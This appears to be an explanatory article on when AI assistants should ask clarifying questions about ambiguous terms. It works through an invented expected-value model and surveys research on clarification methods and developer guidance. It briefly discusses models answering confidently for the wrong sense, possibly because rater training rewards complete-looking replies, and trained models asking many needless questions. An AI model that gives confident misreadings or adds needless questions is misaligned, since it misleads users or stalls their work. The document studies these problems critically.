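Participants expected about two-thirds of people to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Even those whose answers hardly anyone shared usually believed they were in the majority. Participants' estimates rose only for questions on which at least 80% of people agreed. Someone who understands a word in an unusual way would therefore feel about as typical as someone who understands it in a common way.

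Specialists can make the same mistake about each other's vocabulary. Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words* describes workshops for climate scientists and economists run by the neuroscientist Kris De Meyer. The scientists tended to think of uncertainty as something they could calculate, while the economists thought of it as not knowing. They also disagreed about what made a risk estimate "conservative", which meant avoiding exaggeration to the scientists and assuming the worst case to the economists.

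De Meyer once gave participants two coloured lenses, one for each profession's idea of risk, and told them to keep in mind which one applied when someone spoke. By De Meyer's account, this worked for about half an hour, but within two hours they had forgotten the distinction. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that explaining a term with more than one meaning once, at the start of a long conversation, may not be enough.

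### How much of this applies to chat

None of these studies involved an AI assistant, and a mismatch could be easier to notice in a chat than in a survey. Survey respondents may misread a word the researcher chose, whereas in a chat the user often supplies the ambiguous word and the assistant may misread it. A user who knows what they meant, like the chemist who receives advice about cut-offs, may therefore find the answer odd. A survey interviewer who hears "yes" to the furniture question gets no such clue, because "yes" is a sensible answer.

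The clue is more useful when the possible answers look more different. A chemist who wants a lower detection limit could easily accept advice on making the calibration curve steeper, because both answers might recommend a probe with a stronger response. The chemist might find out only later that the noise had risen too. The furniture question is similar, since the official and everyday meanings overlap almost completely. The survey experiments may therefore be a better guide to closely related meanings than to meanings as different as the two meanings of "bias".

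Users also have more reason to care about the meaning than survey respondents do, because when a respondent misunderstands a question, the consequences fall on the researcher. Conrad and Schober describe an experiment in which some people answered survey questions and others looked up information, such as the rent for a home with a certain number of bedrooms. Both groups could click to see whether a den used as a bedroom counted as one. In the hard cases, the survey respondents checked the definition 23.4% of the time. The people looking for information checked it twice as often (47.7%), but still less than half the time.

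Users know what they mean by a word they chose, but lose that advantage when they repeat someone else's. A technician repeating a supervisor's request has to interpret it, much as a survey respondent has to interpret a word that a government agency chose. Users also have to interpret the assistant's own words, and can misread a claim that a change "will improve sensitivity" just as a patient can misread "impressive".

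An assistant also gets fewer hints that something is wrong. On the telephone, people who needed an explanation but didn't ask for one were more likely to pause, say "um" or describe their situation instead of answering. A typed message leaves out the pauses and the "um", but may still include the description. If a user writes "My supervisor says the assay needs more sensitivity", the assistant can tell that the user is repeating the supervisor's word and may not notice if the assistant misinterprets it.

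## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

A clarifying question protects users who would not notice a wrong answer, but it delays everyone whose meaning the assistant would have guessed correctly. Whether to ask depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how likely the user is to notice a wrong guess, and how much harm an unnoticed one would do. A short calculation can combine these three factors.

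### The expected value of each reply

The expected value of a reply is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability that the user intends the most likely reading, and $q$ the probability that the user notices when the assistant has chosen the wrong one.

All the values in this example are invented. A right answer is worth 1. A wrong reading that the user notices is worth 0.8, because the user can correct it and get the right answer a little later. An unnoticed misreading is worth −2, because the technician might change the cut-off and report unreliable results for weeks. If the assistant answers without asking, the expected value is

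$$V = p + (1-p)\left[0.8q - 2(1-q)\right] - c$$

where $c$ is the cost of any extra words. For a silent assumption, $c$ is 0 and $q$ is 0.2. For a stated reading, $c$ is 0.02 because the user has an extra clause to read, and $q$ rises to 0.6 because that clause gives the user something to check. A clarifying question costs 0.15 and then leads to the right answer, so it is worth 0.85 whatever $p$ is.

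Suppose $p$ is 0.7 and 100 technicians ask about their assays. If the assistant assumes a meaning without saying so, 70 get the right answer, 6 notice that theirs is wrong, and 24 get a wrong answer without noticing. The total is 70 + 4.8 − 48 = 26.8, or about 0.27 each. If the assistant states the meaning it assumed, 18 notice the wrong answer and 12 don't, which raises the average to 0.58.

| Reply | $p$ = 0.7 | $p$ = 0.9 | $p$ = 0.95 |
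|---|---|---|---|
| Silent assumption | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Stated reading | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Clarifying question | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Asking is the best of the three options when $p$ is below about 0.90. Stating the assumed reading is best between about 0.90 and 0.98, and assuming it silently is best only above about 0.98. In the earlier example, where 900 of 1,000 users meant the diagnostic sense, asking and stating are almost exactly tied.

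At $p$ = 0.7, stating the assumed meaning instead of assuming it silently gains 0.32, and asking a question instead gains a further 0.27. A single clause stating the assumed meaning therefore provides more than half of the improvement, which matters when the assistant can't ask because the user has left it to work alone.

### Stakes and the chance of noticing

The 0.90 threshold depends heavily on how harmful an unnoticed misreading is. If it only wastes the user's time and is worth 0 instead of −2, asking beats a stated reading only when $p$ is below 0.75. If it is worth −10, perhaps because the laboratory sends results to patients, asking is better up to $p$ = 0.97.

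The chance of noticing matters just as much. In OpenAI's Giants example, $q$ is close to 1 because a fan would recognise the wrong roster. If three teams are equally likely, a silent guess is worth about 0.87, slightly more than the 0.85 for a question. OpenAI counts that guess as a violation, but on these numbers it does little harm. The same one-in-three guess about "sensitivity", with $q$ at 0.2, is worth −0.63. (One in three is roughly the assistant's position when a user mentions a flat calibration curve, as in the earlier example.)

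The formula also uses one value of $q$ for everybody. An experienced chemist might notice 90% of wrong readings when the assistant states its assumption. At $p$ = 0.7, a stated reading is then worth 0.84 to the chemist, so a question adds almost nothing. For a new technician who notices only 20%, the stated reading is worth 0.25. Asking therefore helps mainly the technician, but the assistant often can't tell which one it is talking to. Survey experiments in which people accepted mismatched meanings without asking for help suggest that developers shouldn't assume a high $q$.

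The value of 0.8 for a noticed error applies only if the user notices the error before acting. If the assistant controls the laboratory's software and applies the new cut-off itself, the user may discover the mistake only after the results have gone out. A noticed error might then be worth little more than an unnoticed one.

### When users answer the question wrongly

So far the calculation has assumed that a question always reveals what the user means. Suppose instead that 5% of users choose the wrong option and never find out. The value of asking becomes

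$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-2) - 0.15 = 0.70$$

Asking now beats answering with a stated reading only when $p$ is below about 0.79. At $p$ = 0.7, asking scores 0.70 and the stated reading scores 0.58, but asking would score lower than the stated reading if more than about 9% of users answered the question incorrectly.

An assistant's estimate of $p$ may be badly off, since models' confidence is unreliable. Whether an unsure assistant should lean towards asking depends on how often users answer the question wrongly. If they always answer correctly, asking when $p$ is really 0.95 loses only 0.06 compared with stating a reading, while failing to ask when $p$ is really 0.7 loses 0.27, so the assistant should lean towards asking. If 5% of users answer wrongly, the unnecessary question loses 0.21 and failing to ask loses only 0.12, so it should lean against asking.

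High stakes don't always favour asking either. If an unnoticed misreading is scored at −10, the threshold is 0.97 when users always answer correctly but falls to 0.85 when 5% of them answer wrongly, because a wrong answer does as much harm as a wrong guess.

The users who most need a clarifying question may also be the most likely to answer it wrongly. For the technician who notices only 20% of stated misreadings, asking is still worthwhile at $p$ = 0.7 unless more than 20% of such users answer wrongly. An assistant can reduce that rate by describing outcomes instead of naming senses, and by including "I'm not sure" as an option. A technician who picks that can go back to the supervisor, which is probably the best result available.

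### INTENT-SIM

To use the calculation, an assistant needs an estimate of how likely each reading is. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) proposes INTENT-SIM, a method that estimates how divided users would be by simulating their replies to a clarifying question.

The model first writes one clarifying question about the user's request. It then answers that question ten times while playing the user, with some randomness so the answers can differ. A second, smaller model groups answers that mean the same thing. The method then calculates the entropy of the groups, using the same formula as semantic entropy. High entropy means the simulated users wanted different things, so the assistant should ask the question.

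In one example, a user asks, "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" The model asks whether the user means awards won or nominations, and 80% of the simulated users mean awards won, which gives an entropy of 0.50. In another, the user asks for a translation of "There, on the trunk", and 60% of the simulated users mean the back of a car while 40% mean a large box, which gives an entropy of 0.67. An assistant that could ask only one question should ask about the trunk, because higher entropy means more uncertainty about what the user meant.

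Simulated users would disagree about what the assay question means, but they would all interpret the earlier question about a PCR kit's cut-off the same way. The entropy for the PCR question should therefore be near 0, even if the model doesn't know the answer.

Hou and colleagues' method also separates doubt about the user's meaning from doubt about the facts. INTENT-SIM measures whether users mean different things but, unlike their method, doesn't check whether those meanings lead to different advice. It could therefore trigger a question whose answer wouldn't change the advice.

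Entropy is also an imperfect substitute for $p$, and it doesn't measure harm. If 70% of users mean one thing and 30% another, the entropy is 0.61. If 70% mean one thing and the rest are split equally among three other meanings, it is 0.94. The best guess has a 0.7 chance of being right in both cases, so the expected value of guessing is the same if all the wrong readings do equal harm.

### How well INTENT-SIM worked

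Zhang and Choi tested the method on question answering, English-to-French translation, and inference, which here means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In their manual analysis, word sense accounted for 48% of the ambiguities in question answering (counting names that could refer to several things), 44% in inference, and all of them in translation.

In one test, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 51.8% to 61.8% on questions where the intended meaning was sampled from what people had probably meant. When every possible meaning counted equally, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 40.8%. The larger second gain suggests that clarifying questions help most when a user intends one of the rarer meanings. But the model was often wrong even after clarification, so the value of 1 for a right answer after a clarifying question is optimistic for a weak model.

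A clarifying question is worth asking only if the assistant can use the reply. In translation, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 50.0% to 85.8% but lowered the accuracy of two small Llama 2 models to 43.2% and 40.9%.

The researchers then compared INTENT-SIM with three other ways of choosing when to ask. The first asks when the model gives its own answer a low probability. The second, Self-Ask, prompts the model to state whether it needs a follow-up question. The third measures the entropy of repeated answers. AUROC here measures how well each method ranks requests that would benefit from clarification above those that wouldn't, and a score of 0.5 is still no better than guessing.

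| Task and model | Probability of the answer | Self-Ask | Entropy of answers | INTENT-SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, GPT-3 | 0.547 | 0.371 | 0.531 | 0.512 |
| Inference, Llama 2 7B | 0.416 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.531 |
| Inference, Llama 2 13B | 0.526 | 0.462 | 0.525 | 0.544 |
| Question answering, GPT-3 | 0.590 | 0.538 | 0.625 | 0.628 |
| Question answering, Llama 2 7B | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.532 | 0.501 |
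| Question answering, Llama 2 13B | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.552 | 0.570 |

INTENT-SIM had the best score in four of the six settings, and its lead was statistically significant in three. But all the scores were low. INTENT-SIM averaged 0.548 across the six settings, compared with 0.539 for the entropy of answers, so simulating users worked only slightly better than repeating the question and measuring how much the answers varied.

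The researchers also limited each method to requesting clarification for 10%, 20% or 30% of the inputs. At the 30% limit on question answering, INTENT-SIM gave GPT-3 49% of the improvement it would have got from clarifying every question, compared with 30% for choosing at random. That is a useful gain, but choosing questions by the entropy of answers produced exactly the same accuracy at all three limits, even though INTENT-SIM's AUROC lead of 0.003 in this setting counted as significant.

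The test made asking look easier than it is. GPT-3.5 wrote the clarifying questions after seeing the possible interpretations, and it wrote the replies to match the intended one. No simulated user misunderstood a question or gave up, so the results correspond to the 0.85 case in the calculation, not the 0.70 case. Zhang and Choi designed the test this way to separate the decision to ask from the skill of asking.

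These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably simulate users much better. But a simulated user can still only ask for a sense that the model generates.

### What OpenAI tells its models

In its Model Spec, OpenAI says the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The assistant should usually attempt the task and tell the user what further information would help. It should ask first if the task is too ambiguous or the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. OpenAI adds that trivial questions waste the user's time and that stating an assumption may work better.

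Its examples show how the default changes with the situation. If a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the assistant should ask for the name of the medicine, and guessing that it is ibuprofen is a violation. If a developer asks for Python code to be rewritten in JavaScript and wants only code in reply, asking which software will run it is a violation. The assistant should instead pick one and name it in a code comment, which lets it state its assumption even when the output format is strict.

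OpenAI also ranks outcomes, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The invented values for the assay give the same order if no answer is worth 0. A right answer is worth 1 when the assistant leaves its assumption unstated and 0.98 when it states it. A wrong answer averages −0.34 with the assumption stated and −1.44 without. But whether a question is worthwhile depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, which a ranking doesn't include.

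These instructions come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list newer versions from December 2025 and August 2026. The listed changes don't mention clarifying questions, although both updates included small unspecified edits. The August version clarifies how assistants should handle false premises, but "How do I raise the sensitivity of my assay?" is ambiguous and contains no false premise.

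The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target that is usually up to three months ahead of current behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* recommends that developers add instructions to guard against overconfident answers to ambiguous queries, so developers evidently can't rely on the models' default behaviour alone.

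### What Anthropic tells its models

Anthropic publishes its apps' system prompts, the instructions given to the model at the start of every conversation. In 2026 these consistently favoured attempting an answer first. The most detailed version, the earliest entry in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), says that people usually want a reasonable attempt when a request leaves minor details open, and that Claude should ask first only if it can't answer without the missing information, such as an attachment that isn't there. It also tells Claude to try any tool that could settle the ambiguity before asking. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, identified this passage as new in April.

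By November, Anthropic had removed the passage from the Opus 4.7 prompt but kept a shorter rule that Claude should try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification, and should ask no more than one question per response. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has the same rule. The September prompt in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026) also has Claude attempt an answer before asking, but doesn't limit the number of questions.

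The November prompt for Opus 5 makes an exception for high stakes. If someone asks about an over-the-counter medicine for a child without giving the child's age or weight, Claude should ask for both. It should then look for the product's label, and if it can't find one, it should not give a dose from memory. This exception fits the expected-value calculation well, because a parent is unlikely to notice a wrong dose and, according to the prompt, a small error could seriously harm an infant. But it covers only children's medicines, so it would not help a technician whose mistake about a cut-off could also affect patients.

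The April test, whether a request is unanswerable, fits overloaded terms poorly. The assay question can be answered in three different ways, so an assistant that applied the test literally would never ask what "sensitivity" meant, even if all three senses were equally likely. The shorter rule requires an attempt but doesn't require the assistant to state its assumption, so a silent assumption and a stated reading would both satisfy it. At $p$ = 0.7, those two replies differ by more than a stated reading and a question do.

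Comparing the companies' documents has limits. The Model Spec sets goals for training, while a system prompt adds instructions to a model that already has many habits from training. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company publishes only one version of each current prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and the prompts don't apply to software that developers build on Claude.

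### The case for attempting and the case for asking

For most requests, both companies prefer an attempt to a clarifying question, and that preference is easy to defend. Someone who asks for a limerick about a cat hasn't specified the cat's name, colour or temperament. A draft takes seconds to read, the user can see immediately what is wrong with it, and it may suggest ideas the user had not considered. In the calculation, $q$ is close to 1 and a wrong guess does little harm. Asking about each detail would take longer than writing a second draft.

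OpenAI and Anthropic appear to differ on some personal requests. When a user wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband, OpenAI prefers that the assistant ask about tone and shared memories, and counts a generic card as a violation. Anthropic's rule suggests drafting something first. Either approach seems fine, because the user can judge the card.

Asking first makes more sense when a wrong answer looks complete, as "lower the cut-off" does to the technician. OpenAI recommends that, where feasible, the assistant ask its question and start preliminary work at the same time, which avoids a delay. This works well when the preliminary work is a search or a draft for later, but less well when the assistant gives full instructions for one sense of the term and adds its question at the end, because the technician may follow them without reading the question.

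A fair objection to asking first is that people won't tolerate an assistant that questions every technical word. The 0.15 in the example is the penalty for one question, and the penalty for the tenth in an afternoon is probably higher than for the first. Users who come to expect interruptions might also click through the questions without reading them, which would raise the share of wrong answers. So an assistant should ask only about terms whose meanings lead to different actions, and remember the answers for the rest of the conversation.

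### Looking the term up first

Trying available sources before asking, as both companies have recommended, saves the user effort and may settle a question that the technician can't answer.

Suppose a search delays the reply at a cost of 0.03 and finds the intended meaning half the time. If it fails, the assistant asks, and the user answers correctly. The expected value is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.85 - 0.03 = 0.895$$

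which is better than the 0.85 from asking immediately. With these costs, a search is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. Wu and Xiao's search tool found the relevant contract definition 29% to 44% of the time, which would be enough.

Looking for a definition first can lose its advantage over asking if the definition comes from the wrong context. If the assistant relies on the definition silently and the user never notices the mistake, looking first is worse than asking when more than 3% of the definitions it finds are wrong. If the assistant names its source ("Your protocol uses 'sensitivity' for the detection limit") and 60% of users catch a wrong definition, the threshold rises to about 5%. The user's own protocol might have an error rate that low, but a general web search probably wouldn't.

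## How often models ask, and how they are trained to ask

Language models rarely ask clarifying questions unless someone instructs them to. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured this with 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. Human annotators had labelled 575 of them ambiguous and the other 425 unambiguous. Ten models took two separate tests. In one, they judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the other, they answered each question, and GPT-5 nano checked whether the response contained a clarifying question.

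### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Ambiguous questions labelled correctly | Unambiguous questions labelled correctly | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 31.8% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
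| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Nine of the ten models labelled more than half of the ambiguous questions correctly, but none asked about more than 4.9% of them. The four models not in the table asked about less than 1% of them.

Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous but don't show it. The models' labels support this only weakly, because most of the models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o correctly flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions but also flagged 62% of the unambiguous ones. The ten models' average scores across the two kinds of question ranged from 51% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked clarifying questions most often, but it asked them slightly more often when the question was unambiguous,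 so its asking didn't show that it had detected an ambiguity.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made most of them ask even less. On ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. This is a risk for an assistant that looks a term up before asking. If it finds a protocol about cut-offs, it may stop considering whether the technician meant something else.

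The models were at least a year old when the study came out, and few of its questions concern jargon. A typical one is "Who played Annie?", where the answer depends on the version of the film. Asking rarely is also not always a fault. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) points out that AmbigQA counts "Who took control of the Italian government in 1922?" as ambiguous because both Mussolini and the Fascists are valid answers, although a model could give both in one sentence.

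### Newer models

Models from 2026 still tend to answer before asking for clarification. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in conversations with simulated users, who each had one reading of an ambiguous question in mind. The simulated user corrected the model if it answered for a different reading, supplied the missing detail if it asked a relevant question, and told it to use its best judgment if it asked an irrelevant one.

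With no instructions about ambiguity, GPT-5.4 made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation on AmbigQA and Claude Opus 4.6 made 0.88. These numbers are high partly because the researchers gave every reading of a question equal weight. They used 3,649 readings of 1,142 questions, so a model that always answered for a single reading would be right the first time for about 31% of users, close to the 32% with whom GPT-5.4 had a trouble-free conversation.

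The researchers then tried several ways of getting GPT-5.4 to ask, including INTENT-SIM, which simulates users' replies to decide whether a question is worth asking.

| Method | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Model turns | Trouble-free conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.90 | 31.8% |
| INTENT-SIM | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 29.6% |
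| Told to ask about any ambiguity | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.20 | 24.6% |
| Optimised prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.10 | 39.5% |

Telling the model to ask removed about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions, but conversations became more than twice as long and the model kept repeating questions. INTENT-SIM made almost no difference, even with a much stronger model than those in its original tests. The researchers wrote the optimised prompt after using an AI coding tool to find recurring mistakes in 600 conversations. This prompt gave the best balance but still left most of the wrong assumptions.

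The simulated users noticed every wrong assumption, so each one cost only an extra turn, unlike a misreading that a technician doesn't notice.

How often a model asks also depends on the model and the task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that in 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. One of GPT-5.2's questions was about a term with a local meaning. It asked whether "Q1" meant the first quarter of the company's financial year or of the calendar year. Claude did better overall than GPT-5.2 while asking fewer questions, although other differences between the models could explain that.

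In programming, *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked fewer questions than the ambiguous requirements called for. Letting a model reason for longer did not make it ask more. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than most, but many of its questions missed the important ambiguities.

### Why training may discourage questions

Developers often train models on the preferences of raters, who read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this discourages clarifying questions because raters never see what a question would lead to. If a user asks how to increase a test's sensitivity, "Lower the cut-off" looks more complete than "Do you want to catch more true cases or detect smaller amounts?"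 A rater who reads "sensitivity" in the diagnostic sense, as the first reply does, will see nothing wrong with that reply.

Su and Cardie offer a similar explanation. It is plausible, but neither study examined the preference data behind the commercial models. Developers may also want their models to answer first, as Anthropic's system prompts instruct.

### Scoring a question by the answer it leads to

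Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to continue the conversation before rating the reply:

1. Take a question for which annotators have given several correct answers, and treat each answer as what one user wants.
2. Have a model write six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Simulate each user's reply to each clarifying question.
4. Have the model answer again, now with the user's reply.
5. Score each clarifying question by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. Score the direct answer in the same way, and let it win any tie.
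6. Train the model to prefer the candidates with higher scores.

Suppose three technicians ask about the "sensitivity" of their assays: one means diagnostic sensitivity, one means the slope, and one means the detection limit. The answer "Lower the cut-off" helps only the first, so it scores 1/3. "Could you tell me more?" also scores 1/3 if the replies don't reveal the sense and the model then advises lowering the cut-off anyway, and in a tie the direct answer is preferred. "Do you mean diagnostic or analytical sensitivity?" scores 2/3 if the model takes "analytical" to mean the slope, because the technician who wants a lower detection limit still gets the wrong advice. A question that separates all three senses scores 1.

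The researchers tested this on three small models, scoring the answers from 0 to 100. Llama 3 scored 24.8 when it answered directly. When it always asked a question first, it scored 30.9 if it had been trained on questions ranked by a conventional reward model, which rates a single reply, and 36.5 if the questions had been ranked by their outcomes. Ranking by outcomes therefore helped the model learn which question to ask.

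The training did much less to teach a model when to ask. When Llama 2 could choose between asking for clarification and answering, the training raised the share of questions on which it asked from 12% to 56%, and its score from 21.3 to 24.3. But its choices matched the human ambiguity labels only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. These figures imply that it asked for clarification on roughly 58% of the ambiguous questions and 53% of the unambiguous ones.

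Some of the extra questions were useful, since asking also improved answers to unambiguous questions. However, the simulated user knew the correct answer and may have given hints that a real user could not.

### Teaching a model when not to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* describes a newer method, CIGAsk, which rewards the choice of question and the decision to ask separately. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, score a clarifying question by how much the user's reply helps a model predict the correct answer $y^*$:

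$$G = \log P(y^* \mid \text{with the reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{without the reply})$$

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If the reply only repeats the original request, the gain is close to 0. A frozen copy of the model calculates these probabilities, so the scoring doesn't shift as the model learns.

The model also gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 if it doesn't ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear request directly, though it still earns a reward for a correct answer.

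Li and colleagues tested the method on questions about financial tables, such as one in which the user asked for an amount but didn't say which of two years they meant. Answer quality is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Answer quality | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before this training | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with both rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
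| Without the reward for informative replies | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the reward for when to ask | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B with both rewards | 0.774 | 81.3% | 3.1% |

The 26% matters more than it might seem, because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the trained Qwen model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 61% of its questions would be needless. For the Gemma model, the figure would be about 17%. Most users would probably prefer the Gemma model despite its slightly lower score. (The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be chance.)

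The model's habit of asking carried over only partly to other kinds of question. On NQ Open, a set of search questions it had not trained on, it asked for clarification on 9.4% of the questions. Li and colleagues present this rate as suitably cautious. But Zhang and colleagues report that annotators found about 56% of NQ Open questions ambiguous, so the model probably missed most of the ambiguous ones.

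Another way to reduce needless questions is to train models on requests that only look ambiguous. At IBM, He and colleagues built a dataset of about 3,900 conversations that includes 821 such requests. For example, "When are the services of this division available?" is clear if the user has already named the division. A model with about 3 billion parameters, trained on this dataset, judged whether a request needed clarification with 96.6% accuracy. It beat seven models that were prompted but not trained on the dataset, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that relevant examples can matter more than a model's size. But the test conversations came from the same dataset, so accuracy could be much lower in a laboratory's chats.

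### From simulated users to real ones

Training models with simulated users can help real people. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) hid details from descriptions of photographs and trained a small model to recover them by questioning a simulated user. They compared it with the untrained version in 456 sessions with 76 people. Each person tried to reproduce a photograph with an image generator and could stop answering questions at any time.

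With the trained model, people answered 2.81 questions per session instead of 4.90 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and their images were closer to the photograph. The questions were about 21 words longer, so people read and wrote slightly more overall. Both versions kept asking until the person stopped them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would teach a model when a question is unnecessary.

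The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew what they wanted. The simulated users in all this research also always know what they want. Training can therefore reward questions that only an expert could answer, such as "Do you mean diagnostic or analytical sensitivity?" Developers could address this by simulating some users who can describe their problem but don't know the technical terms.

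### What makes a good question about a term

If a model asks "What do you mean by 'sensitivity'?", the user has to define the word. A chemist could do that, but a technician repeating a supervisor's request may only be able to offer another vague phrase, such as "how well it detects things". In an example from Li and colleagues' financial questions, a model asked for more context, the simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant, received the date, and gave the right figure.

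Naming the possible meanings makes the user's job easier, because people can often recognise what they need even if they could not define it, provided they understand the names.

| Question to the technician | What is good or bad about it |
|---|---|
| "What do you mean by 'sensitivity'?" | The technician has to define a word that someone else chose. |
| "Can you tell me more about your assay?" | The technician could write a paragraph without revealing the meaning. |
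| "Do you mean diagnostic or analytical sensitivity?" | The technician has to know both terms, and "analytical" still covers two senses. |
| "What substance does your assay detect?" | The answer is easy to give, but all three senses could still apply. |
| "Are you missing samples that should be positive, getting almost the same signal at different concentrations, or failing to tell small amounts from blanks?" | The technician can choose by thinking about results they have seen. |

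The best format depends on how many possible meanings the term has. In He and colleagues' dataset, clarifications give a short description or answer for each option when there are two or three, only list the options when there are about four to eight, and ask an open question when there are more. "Sensitivity" has few enough senses for the assistant to explain each one, but if an abbreviation has dozens of expansions, the assistant should ask about the subject of the document instead.

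### Adobe's "dataset or segment?"

Adobe built a system called ECLAIR to help its workplace assistant ask this kind of specific question. The assistant serves businesses that use Adobe's software to manage customer data. A user might type only "ABC" when a dataset and a segment (a defined group of customers) both have that name. The *ECLAIR* paper (Murzaku, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "What do you mean by ABC?" with the more specific "Do you mean the dataset or the segment?"

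ECLAIR can offer those options because it checks Adobe's records. Separate components look for general ambiguity, requests that could concern several Adobe products, names that match several database entries, and Adobe's own terminology. A language model receives all their findings in one prompt, decides whether to ask and, if so, writes the question. The user can answer by clicking a button.

Murzaku and colleagues compared ECLAIR with a simpler system on 100 difficult queries from real users. The simpler system used an ambiguity detector, followed by GPT-3.5 with ten examples of good questions. With ECLAIR, the share of clarifying questions that were necessary rose from 73.2% to 90.4%, but the share of ambiguous queries it caught fell from 83.3% to 63.5%. These percentages imply that the simpler system asked 82 questions, 22 of them unnecessary, and missed 12 queries that needed one, while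 ECLAIR asked 52, 5 of them unnecessary, and missed 27.

Adobe aimed for at least 98% of questions to be necessary. That goal makes sense if users can easily see that they have opened a segment instead of a dataset, but it would be a poor one for the assay question.

The evidence that ECLAIR's questions were better worded is thin. They scored 0.886 for similarity to questions written by people, while the simpler system's questions scored 0.868 and the annotators' questions scored 0.904 when compared with one another. These scores don't show whether users could answer the questions, and Adobe had not yet run a user study.

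### When the user does not know which sense they need

A list of options can also mislead a user if the right one is missing. *ASK* (Sahay, Tekumalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer whose wired earphones won't connect. The system finds only support articles about wireless earphones, so its question offers only wireless problems. An assistant could make the same mistake in a laboratory that has many documents about cut-offs and few about calibration curves.

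A system developed at Amazon first estimates how vague a request is. If the request is very vague, it asks about a broad feature of the problem, such as the type of connection. If the request is fairly specific, it offers options drawn from the pages it has retrieved. In a test on product searches with simulated customers, asking only about broad features put the right product in the top five results 40.1% of the time, compared with 38.1% for using only the retrieved pages and 40.2% for switching between the two. The broad questions therefore accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

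Amazon also tried the system in a troubleshooting chatbot for four weeks. Sahay and colleagues report that 35% more customers used self-service troubleshooting and that contacts with support staff fell by 12.7%. The trial tested the whole system, so the wording of the questions may explain only part of these changes.

The assistant can likewise ask the technician about the assay without mentioning sensitivity. "Does your assay report positive or negative, or does it report a concentration?" is easy to answer by looking at a results sheet. If it reports a concentration, the diagnostic sense becomes less likely, and the assistant can ask whether the trouble is with small amounts or with telling different concentrations apart. If it reports positive or negative, the diagnostic sense becomes more likely, but the supervisor could still want a lower detection limit.

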